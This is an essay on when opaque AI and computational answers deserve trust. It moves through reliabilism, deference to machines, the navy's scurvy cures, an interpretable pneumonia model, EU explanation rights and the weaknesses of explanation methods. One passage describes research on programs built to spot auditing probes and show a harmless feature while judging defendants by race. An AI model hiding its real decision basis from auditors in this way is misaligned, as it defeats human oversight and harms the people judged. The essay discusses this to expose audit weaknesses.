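Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, argues differently that one outrageous error can be reason enough to stop trusting a process, even if the error barely changes its success rate. Durán illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its navigation software came partly from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The Ariane 5 flew differently, and the value was too large. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

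Durán defends reliabilism by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error does not recur when people run the program again under the same conditions, he counts it as bad luck, and they may go on trusting the program. If it does recur, they should look for an indicator of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For the Ariane 5, he thinks the indicators were incorrect. This is a sensible way to investigate a failure, but it is less useful beforehand, because the Ariane 4 flights looked like good evidence until the Ariane 5 launch.

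Everyone could see that the rocket had failed, but a program's mistake can be harder to notice. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user and "shopper" because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. A doctor who saw only the result would have had no reason to ask about her pets.

Unnoticed errors can make a more accurate program worse in practice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one program is wrong in 2% of cases but gives reasons that let doctors catch three quarters of its errors. Then 0.5% of its diagnoses are errors that get through. A second program is wrong in only 1% of cases but gives doctors nothing to check, so the whole 1% gets through. (Doctors might also overrule the first program when it was right, which would reduce its advantage.)

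Defenders of opaque programs can reply that people should test the doctor and the program together, as the Swedish mammography trial did. Schmidt and Blatt give another reason to do so with the example of a rescue robot that labels what its camera sees, for instance "door, 100%". A beginner may take this to mean there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, so a police officer who doesn't know this might think a laboratory contaminated by a spill was safe. The same software can therefore be part of a reliable process with one user and an unreliable one with another.

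A person and a program may do better together than either does alone, but Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people can measure this only once they know the right answers. Such a measurement doesn't tell a doctor what to do when she and the program disagree about the patient in front of her.

### Deferring to a machine and to a human expert

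The obvious suggestion is to go with whoever is right more often. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the program is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases:

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23.

When the program and a doctor disagree, the program is right in 19 of every 23 cases, so a doctor who always sided with herself would be wrong in more than four out of five of them.

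In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses this line of thought as the "track-record" argument. Its defenders conclude that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, because mixing the two would lower accuracy. On the definition Lange favours, an authority is much better placed than another person to find out the truth in some field and is able and prepared to help them do so, and the other person correctly recognises this. Lange thinks some machines could qualify, as long as being an authority does not require having beliefs.

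Patients defer to human experts without following their reasoning, and human experts can be tired or biased in ways that a machine is not. But a patient can ask a doctor whether she has considered a recent trip abroad. A doctor may also hesitate, contradict herself or break the rules of her profession, and other people can take that as a warning. Lange argues that machines usually give fewer such signs, so their users may come to think of them as infallible. He therefore rejects complete replacement. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

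- The question lies outside the field in which the machine has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human expert or another machine of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the machine plausibly did not take into account.

People should defer to the program unless they know of a reason its record doesn't apply to the case at hand. For example, the program's 95% record is irrelevant if a nurse knows that the scan belongs to a different patient.

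Lange describes this as adding the machine's answer to one's own reasons. In practice it is close to replacing them, since a user whose doubts fit none of the four situations defers. Given the arithmetic above, deferring may be right. The last situation is the harder problem, because the user of an opaque machine often cannot find out what it took into account. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some narrow medical-imaging programs come close.

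His list also shows what was wrong with trusting Simon, Tymoczko's Martian genius. Simon's record came from theorems he had proved in the usual way, and it did not cover those he announced without proof.

### An answer unlike any before

Simon's new results were at least still mathematics. Suppose that a machine has been right in 99% of its engineering proposals and now proposes the climate intervention. Say there is a 50% chance that its record carries over to climates, and that if it doesn't, the proposal has a 20% chance of working. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall chance of

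0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 59.5%.

Suppose the machine has been right in 99.99% of its engineering proposals, rather than 99%. The chance that this proposal is right rises to 60%. Making a hundredth as many errors adds only half a percentage point, because nearly all the doubt is about whether the record applies. If the record were still 99% but the chance that it applies rose from 50% to 80%, the result would be about 83%.

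A machine might have made forty unprecedented proposals, thirty of which worked. That record would be relevant, and better evidence than forty routine successes. But each proposal would be new in its own way, so the machine's success with a new alloy and a new antibiotic would be little evidence that it was right about clouds.

Durán discusses how researchers early in the COVID-19 pandemic used a system from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help, which led them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system displayed connections between drugs, genes and diseases, so the researchers could see why the drug was promising. Baricitinib acts on one protein that helps the virus enter cells and on others that carry signals in the immune system. Durán then imagines a version that suggests a drug from data analysis alone, with no biology built in. He says researchers would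 be justified in believing this suggestion, though "surely not at face value", only once they had connected it with what they knew about the disease and clinical trials had shown the drug's value.

This is a large concession from a leading defender of computational reliabilism, because it means that a new, unexplained suggestion needs its own tests. The real system gave reasons for its suggestion, and other doctors still objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients whose immune systems were already weak.

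Sometimes nobody can run such a test. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual telescope about as wide as the Earth. The telescopes sample the incoming waves only sparsely, so very different images fit the same data. To produce a single image, programs have to add assumptions, for example about how smooth it is. Nobody can check the result by observing the black hole up close.

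Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable, but should trust machine learning here only where other methods provide independent checks. If methods with different assumptions all produce a ring, the ring probably does not come from any one of those assumptions. They are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to interpret the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Those simulations are opaque too, since scientists don't fully understand why they succeed or fail, and a learning program that depends on them inherits their problems.

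This sense of opacity comes from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who was writing about climate models. Several climate models that agree about the intervention are a weaker check than several independent ways of making an image, because the models may share a mistaken formula for clouds. An independent check would have to come from outside the models, such as from measurements of real clouds.

### The next diagnosis and the only planet

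A hospital can be justified in relying on an opaque process for a diagnosis it makes thousands of times a year, because it can count the outcomes, test its doctors and the program together, check the results for separate groups of patients and stop using the program if the results get worse. A doctor can't tell a woman why her mammogram scored 10, but can tell her how often women with that score turn out to have cancer, and they can decide together what to do. If she has a condition that was rare or absent in the trial, the doctor should give the program's record less weight and look for other evidence.

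For the climate intervention, the argument fails at its first step, which requires good evidence about cases of the same kind, because there are no such cases. The machine's successes in other fields are a reason to take the proposal seriously, and perhaps to spend a good deal of money studying it, even though scientists would ignore the same idea from a source with no record. But those successes are not enough to justify carrying it out, because the stakes are high enough to require more evidence than usual and the first situation on Lange's list already applies.

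Waiting does harm, as it did in Vienna, and people will suffer from the heat while scientists look for reasons. This would be a strong argument for acting now if there were good evidence that the intervention works on a real planet. Semmelweis could show the results of thousands of births to doctors who rejected his explanation.

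## What an explanation adds to a record of success

Suppose the doctors in Vienna had all started washing their hands, and nobody had ever found out why it helped. Their patients would have been just as safe as long as everyone kept washing the same way. The trouble would have started when someone changed the method, perhaps by replacing the chlorine with something cheaper. The British navy made this kind of change to its cure for scurvy.

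### How the navy lost its cure

Scurvy rots the gums, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. Nobody knew about vitamins in 1747, when James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy aboard HMS Salisbury, two men to each. Chick quotes Lind's account in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953). One pair each ate two oranges and a lemon a day. The other pairs took cider, vinegar, sea water, dilute sulphuric acid or a spiced paste. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men who ate it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

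Lind didn't know what in the fruit worked, which became a problem when he tried to preserve it. He recommended boiling down the juice, but according to a 2010 essay by Maciej Cegłowski on Idle Words, he never tested the concentrate. Heat destroys much of the vitamin, and the James Lind Library calls it unsurprising that later observers found no benefit from the concentrate.

Ordinary lemon juice did work. In 1794 HMS Suffolk sailed from England to Madras in 23 weeks with a daily ration of it, and nobody on board had scurvy. The navy adopted the ration in 1795. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

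People were now sure of the effect but could only guess at the reason, and many guessed that it was the acid. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced, in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as the freshest fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so either his crystals were impure or his patients recovered for some other reason. Lind's trial had provided some evidence against this theory, since two other acids, vinegar and sulphuric acid, did not work as well as the fruit, though he had tried each on only two men.

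In 1860 the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly because it preferred to buy from British plantations. Sailors already called both juices "lime juice", and if acid was what cured scurvy, limes should have worked even better, because they are more acidic. But in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick, Hume and colleagues reported experiments in which fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. The navy's lime juice had also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper help to destroy the vitamin.

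For fifteen years hardly anyone noticed, because scurvy takes four to eight months to appear and steamships now usually brought sailors to fresh food before that. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole. Within five weeks half the men in his sledging party were sick, and so were some of the men on the ship who had never missed a dose of lime juice. The crew of the Investigator, which had gone to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, had stayed almost free of scurvy for two hard years. The Admiralty's inquiry into Nares's expedition reached no satisfactory conclusion.

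Doctors began to look for another explanation, but the new evidence was confusing. On an Arctic expedition in the 1890s, one group ate fresh polar bear and stayed healthy without vegetables. The ship's crew disliked bear and ate preserved meat instead. They took lime juice daily under a doctor's supervision, but all of them developed scurvy and two died. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, but the doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by "ptomaines", substances that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat.

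An experiment on monkeys seemed to confirm the poison theory. Monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those that ate meat from a tin opened days before became ill. A third group ate the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day and became less ill, as the old theory would have predicted. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an anonymous article in a medical journal, nevertheless said that the results strongly supported the poison theory, and asked whether lime juice was "a mere fetich".

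On Robert Falcon Scott's 1901 expedition to Antarctica, doctors inspected every tin of food as it was opened, but the men still got scurvy. Fresh seal meat and home-grown cress cured them. Scott therefore wanted seal meat for his next sledge journey, but it was heavy, so he had it boiled repeatedly to drive off the water. That destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy. On Scott's last expedition, in 1911, a naval surgeon favoured the theory that scurvy came from too much acid in the blood. The expedition carried a sodium salt to make the men's blood more alkaline, although a century earlier doctors had thought that acid was the cure.

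### Knowing which changes matter

Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, connects the declining belief in lime juice with how few people understood why citrus fruit worked. But someone who thinks outcomes are what matter could say the navy needed another trial rather than an explanation, since it would have kept the lemons if it had compared them with limes in 1860.

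Later history partly supports this. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich found that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed a disease very like scurvy, and that fresh vegetables or fruit juice cured it. By testing on animals, Chick and her colleagues could measure in 1918 how much limes and lemons differed in preventing scurvy, although nobody isolated vitamin C until 1932.

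But a trial in 1860 would have required someone to suspect that the change mattered. The navy also changed its suppliers, ships and barrels, and it could not have run a trial after every change. Someone who knows that the juice contains a substance that air, heat and copper destroy would know to check the pipes and ignore the colour of the barrels.

The explanation was useful even though it was incomplete. Holst and Frölich didn't know what the substance was, but they knew that drying or long cooking removed much of it from vegetables. That knowledge would have been enough to save many soldiers. Chick reports that early in the eighteenth century an army surgeon named Kramer asked Vienna for help with scurvy among Austrian troops in Hungary. He received a large supply of dried herbs, which were useless, and thousands of men died. In the First World War, British officials were still adding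 dried herbs to soup cubes in the hope of preventing scurvy.

### Foreseeing side effects

In the late nineteenth century scurvy also appeared among the babies of rich families. Their parents fed them cooked cereals and heated cow's milk. Heating made the milk much safer by killing bacteria, but it destroyed the vitamin C. Poorer mothers mostly breastfed their babies and moved them early to adult food, so those babies did not get scurvy.

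Doctors had known for a century that lemon juice cured scurvy, but this gave them no reason to expect heated milk to cause it. Someone who knew about the vitamin could have predicted it. Once doctors identified the disease, they seemed to have to choose between infection and scurvy. The solution was to keep heating the milk and also give the babies onion juice or cooked potato. An explanation can show people how to keep the benefit of an answer and remove the harm.

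An explanation reveals only the side effects that arise through the mechanism it describes. Knowing that aspirin blocks prostaglandins would not reveal any harm the drug does in some other way, so people still have to watch for effects that nobody predicted.

### Repairing a faulty model

A readable model exposed the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a clinical trial that the researchers were planning in the mid-1990s. A program would help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, and the most accurate candidate was a neural network. Given a random patient who died and a random survivor from one set of data, the network ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient a fixed weight, did so 77% of the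 time.

The researchers still chose logistic regression. Nobody could read the network, but they inferred that it must have learned the asthma rule, because a program that produced readable rules had learned it from the same kind of data. They knew ways to fix this error, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so die less often. The network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending these women home.

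This was a costly choice, because the less accurate program would misjudge more patients of other kinds. London's argument for putting accuracy first tells against it. By 2015, though, Caruana and colleagues had a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up a score for each patient:

score = baseline + (effect of age) + (effect of asthma) + …

Each effect has its own graph, and a few more terms cover pairs of features, such as age and cancer together. The model then turns the score into a probability of death:

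probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's score is −2 without the asthma term, and that asthma contributes −0.5. The total, −2.5, means a 7.6% chance of death. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the score returns to −2 and the risk rises to 11.9%. If she instead changes the term to add 0.5, the risk becomes 18.2%. The other terms stay the same, so she can see exactly what her edit changed.

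On data from 14,199 patients, this model scored 0.857 and logistic regression 0.843. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was roughly as good as the network, at least for this problem.

The model had learned the asthma rule again. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is also because these patients are treated earlier or more aggressively. The graph for heart rate looked odd too. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because whoever recorded them had entered every normal rate as zero.

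People can read how the model calculates a risk, but this does not explain pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out the reasons behind its patterns. Doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous only because of what they already knew. In a field without such knowledge, people could have read the same graph and believed it. The rule also does not need repair for every purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get.

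Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, give another reason to prefer readable models. An accurate program helps patients only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a program they can't interpret. They cite a study in which some users wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate. They conclude that a less accurate program may sometimes be better for patients. That is possible, but it would take a trial to show whether it is true of a given program.

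### Knowing when to stop

Someone who knows why an answer works also knows what has to stay the same for it to keep working. The low risk that the pneumonia model predicts for asthma patients holds only as long as hospitals give them intensive care. If a hospital changes its admissions policy, an insurer who understands this should stop relying on that figure the same day, while an insurer who has only the model's record will find out only when the deaths appear in the data.

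Without an explanation, people can keep using something that no longer works. British troops in the Middle East still received preserved lime juice in the First World War, more than fifty years after the navy had switched from lemons to limes. Army doctors reported that it was useless, and researchers who tested official samples found no measurable effect on scurvy.

People can also give up something that works. By 1900 doctors were starting to doubt that fruit prevented scurvy, because limes had failed and they thought limes and lemons were the same remedy. Doctors did not generally accept that scurvy comes from a deficiency until about 1920 (Guly, 2011, *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*). A record of failure or success is hard to interpret when nobody knows which cases count as the same.

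### When one unexplained answer feeds another

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, thinks unexplained answers are more dangerous when there are many of them, because their separate risks can add up to more than anyone expects. He says that people who use answers before anyone has explained them build up "intellectual debt". He doesn't object to every such use. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and he is content to eat a good pizza even if software invented it.

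Zittrain's simplest example is drugs. If nobody knows how the drugs in a set work, the only way to find out whether they are safe together is to try them together. With 20 drugs there are 190 pairs to test, and more than a million combinations of two or more. An explanation of how they work makes the task much smaller, because a pharmacologist can concentrate on drugs that act on the same part of the body. Zittrain says people usually discover the bad combinations after the drugs are on sale.

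Computer systems can also take in each other's output. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used textbook about flies. He watched the prices rise day by day and worked out the rules behind them. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, presumably to be the cheapest. The other always charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that this seller did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Each round of changes therefore multiplied the price by

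0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At one round a day, a book that started at $100 (an invented figure) would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks.

Both rules were easy to understand, and each made sense for the seller who used it. So explaining each part separately is not enough to prevent problems when the parts interact. But because the rules were so simple, Eisen could work out what had happened with a little arithmetic. If two neural networks had set the prices, he might never have learned why the prices rose.

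The pneumonia model could cause a more serious version of the same problem. Suppose a hospital used its predictions to send asthma patients home, and a second program used the falling admissions to plan the number of intensive-care beds. More asthma patients would die, and there would be fewer beds for them when the hospital noticed. The second program might have an excellent record, but that record would date from when doctors decided whom to admit. Replacing human decisions with another program's output can cause a distribution shift in the data a program receives.

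Zittrain wants people to keep a kind of balance sheet of where they rely on unexplained answers, and to give outside researchers access to data and algorithms in wide public use, so that someone can work on the most dangerous cases first. This seems sensible, but a list of systems won't by itself show how they affect one another.

### The heart drugs with a good explanation

All these benefits depend on the explanation being true. In the 1980s many cardiologists had what looked like an excellent explanation of why the drugs encainide and flecainide should save lives. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors already prescribed them to prevent these deaths.

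The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats were suppressed when they first tried the drugs. They randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to continue taking encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989.

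The extra beats did go with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the beats would remove the risk. The drugs also disturbed the heart's electrical activity in ways that could cause fatal rhythms, and this harm outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats.

The ptomaine theory was wrong in a similar way. It correctly predicted that men who ate fresh meat would not get scurvy, so explorers had some evidence for it. Scott then relied on it in a case where it gave the wrong answer, and boiled the seal meat. People use explanations to predict what will happen in cases they haven't tested, which is where a false explanation does the most damage.

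CAST is therefore a strong argument against accepting an explanation instead of testing the outcome. A cardiologist who had no theory but compared deaths in the two groups would have done better than one who trusted the theory and ran no trial. But CAST is a weaker argument against seeking explanations, because the harm came from accepting a false one in place of evidence. Someone with both a trial and a theory can use the theory to decide which changes need a new trial.

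### Is understanding worth having for itself?

Perhaps understanding is also valuable apart from all these uses. Plato raised a version of this question in the *Meno* when he asked why anyone should prefer knowledge to true opinion. Socrates points out that a man with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as a man who knows the way. He answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which were supposed to run away unless tied down. People tie an opinion down by working out why it is true.

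The navy lost its true opinion about lemons in 1860. By ordinary standards it had *known* that lemon juice prevented scurvy, since it had a trial and the hospital's records. But it didn't know why, and Plato's knowledge requires the reason, so in this respect it is closer to what people now call understanding. On his account, the reason is also valuable because it is useful, since it keeps people from losing a true opinion.

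The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. He doubts that the further conditions for knowledge, such as a good justification, make a true belief any better to have. Understanding, however, also requires grasping how facts fit together. In his example, someone reads an accurate account of why the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America and can answer any question about it. Kvanvig says she understands the subject even if she was lucky to pick an accurate book and so does not strictly know what she read.

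Duncan Pritchard also puts understanding above knowledge, though he disagrees about some kinds of luck. Suppose a house burns down and a father tells his young child that faulty wiring caused it. The child now knows why the house burned down, but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard thinks understanding is an achievement of a person's own abilities, and that such achievements are worth having for their own sake. On his view, people who are given the correct reason for a machine's answer may still be in the child's position, unless they can follow how that reason leads to the result.

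Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can include falsehoods. Physicists understand gases partly through a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but for many purposes the errors don't matter. Climate science cannot do without simplified formulas, and on her view it can still provide understanding. But people have to know when a false assumption stops being harmless, as the ptomaine theory did when someone boiled the meat.

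I think a reader persuaded by Kvanvig or Pritchard should still not let a patient die for the sake of understanding. If understanding is valuable in itself, that is a reason to keep studying an answer after people have begun to use it. Many mathematicians are in this position with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Opacity and the link to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a machine people don't understand can still help them understand other things. In her view, understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what the model has found with the thing people want to understand.

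She compares two neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand skin disease even though nobody can follow its calculations. The other is meant to tell from photographs of faces whether people are gay or straight. Little evidence connects the shape of a face with sexual orientation, and the network may be picking up on grooming or the way people pose. The two networks are about equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference between them.

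Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this depends on what "understanding" means. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding. A doctor can learn from the mole network that a mole is probably cancerous. But to explain why the mole is cancerous, she would need to know which of its features matter and how they are connected with the disease, and she can't learn that from the network because it is opaque.

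The asthma case suggests another reply. The dangerous step was to infer that asthma patients need less care because they die less often. As Sullivan would say, that is a weak link between model and world. But researchers discovered it because they could read one of the models. If nobody can tell what a model has learned, it is hard to know which link needs evidence.

For the climate intervention, though, Sullivan seems right that the larger problem is whether real clouds behave like simulated ones. Money might therefore do more good if spent on measuring clouds than on working out how the machine reaches its answers.

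### Reasons owed to other people

A doctor may be satisfied with a program's record, but her patient also has to agree to the treatment. Since a Supreme Court judgment in 2015, British law has required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know about any material risks and reasonable alternatives. It does not require doctors to explain the mechanism, so patients can validly consent to a drug like lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. Patients can also refuse treatment, which nobody living under a climate intervention could do.

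Still, a patient who hears only a risk figure has no reasoning to dispute. Suppose a hospital decides to send a woman with pneumonia home because a program rates her as low risk. If the doctor can tell her that the program treats her asthma as lowering her risk, she can object that every chest infection makes her asthma worse, which she may be the only person in the room to know. Her objection would protect her, and it might also help the hospital find the error in the program.

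Patients do not always value explanations above accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to do so in healthcare than in other fields. That seems reasonable to me, because a sick person benefits directly from a more accurate diagnosis. Someone refused a loan gets nothing from the accuracy of the bank's program, and may want to know whether the refusal was a mistake.

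European law gives people some right to reasons in cases like the loan. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

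Article 86 applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those that help to run critical infrastructure. The list includes software for assessing job applicants, students and people who want credit or public benefits, as well as some systems used in policing, migration and the courts. It also includes software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, so a program like the pneumonia model might be covered if a hospital used it that way. Article 86 would not normally apply to software that reads mammograms, which generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act because it is a medical device.

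The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027. The right is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Under the EU's data protection rules, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a ten-euro-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to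 their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

These rights don't require anyone to know how a neural network reaches its results. Under Article 86, a bank might be able to comply by saying that a program's score counted heavily against an applicant, that a member of staff reviewed it, and that the applicant's debts were the main reason for the refusal. The applicant could then check whether the bank had the right figure for the debts. But if the program is opaque, the bank needs some way to find out whether the debts were the main reason, or the explanation it gives may be plausible but false.

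## Getting an explanation and telling whether it is true

A bank that blames an applicant's debts for a refusal can test this explanation by lowering the debts on a copy of the application, changing nothing else, and running the scoring program again. If the score hardly moves, the debts were probably not the main reason. The bank can also use the explanation to predict how the program will score people it hasn't scored yet, and then check those predictions.

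Any explanation should predict something that nobody used to build it, and changing the cause it names should change the result. The ptomaine theory of scurvy, which blamed tainted tinned meat, fitted much of what explorers had seen, but it failed when Scott's doctors inspected every tin and the men still got scurvy.

Some methods of explaining a machine's answer produce plausible explanations far more reliably than true ones.

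### Using a model that people can read

A program needs no separate explanation if people can read the program itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It may take in more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that an algorithm learned from court records in Florida. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for

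- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check in a few seconds whether the court has applied it correctly.

Rudin rejects many engineers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. She argues that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built supports her view, since it was roughly as accurate as the old neural network.

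Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), accept this for simple patient records but not for images or genetic sequences. A single pixel of a mammogram means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a short rule about it. They say insisting on readable models would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. Rudin's answer is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. A user can see that it matched one beak with another. But the network's measure of similarity is opaque, so the user may not know whether it matched the beak's shape or its colour.

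The disagreement is therefore mostly about images and similar data, and engineers can partly settle it in each case by building both kinds of model and measuring how much accuracy the readable one loses. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the use. Babic and colleagues would put accuracy first in a program that detects irregular heartbeats. But they would accept some loss in a program that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance.

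### Fitting a simple account afterwards

If the accurate model is opaque, engineers can train a simple model to imitate its outputs, and people then read the simple model as an explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a popular method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph. It runs the opaque model on each copy and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most.

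An explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 students, ten of whom trusted the program. Only three still trusted it after seeing explanations from a method called LIME, which highlighted the snow. The explanation is also easy to test by giving the program a photograph of a husky in snow.

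A formula can match a program's decisions without using the same reasons. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even among people of the same age with similar criminal records. Rudin objects that the formula treated the effect of age too simply. Age and criminal record are both correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those two and still produce the pattern the journalists found. The program is secret, so outsiders can't check this by changing one input at a time.

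An explanation can also match most of a program's answers but fail in the most important cases. Suppose an opaque program is wrong about 5 patients in 100, and a sensible-looking formula agrees with it only about the other 95. A doctor might call the formula 95% faithful, even though it gives a different answer from the program whenever the program is wrong.

Even a true explanation may be one of several. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the same decision can almost always be explained in many ways. Say a bank lends to anyone who earns more than £30,000 or has savings of more than £20,000. It refuses someone who earns £29,000 and has £19,000 saved. "You earn too little" and "you have saved too little" are both true, in the sense that fixing either would get the loan. The bank can choose which explanation to give,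 and might pick the one less likely to cause a complaint.

Babic and colleagues also criticise these methods because a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. But an accurate explanation should sometimes change this much, because the program itself can be that sensitive. If the applicant had savings of exactly £20,000, one more pound would hardly matter to a person, but it would change the program's decision.

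Someone can also build a program to deceive these methods. LIME's altered copies often don't resemble real cases, so a program can learn to recognise them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that judged real defendants by race alone but used a harmless feature when it detected an altered copy. LIME then reported the harmless feature as the main reason. A bank that changes an applicant's debts to test a program should therefore keep the altered application realistic.

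For images, the explanation is often a heat map that colours the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of heat map by replacing what a network had learned with random numbers. This ruined the network, so a faithful map should have changed completely, but some kinds hardly changed. They were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which look convincing because people also pay attention to edges.

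### Whether explanations protect people from errors

An imperfect explanation might still help people notice when a program is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The clinicians also saw predictions from a program, and a randomly chosen group saw heat maps as well.

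The researchers had deliberately biased some of the programs, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these programs' predictions highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, so a careful reader had a chance to notice the problem.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary prediction with heat map | +4.4 points |
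| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with heat map | −9.1 points |

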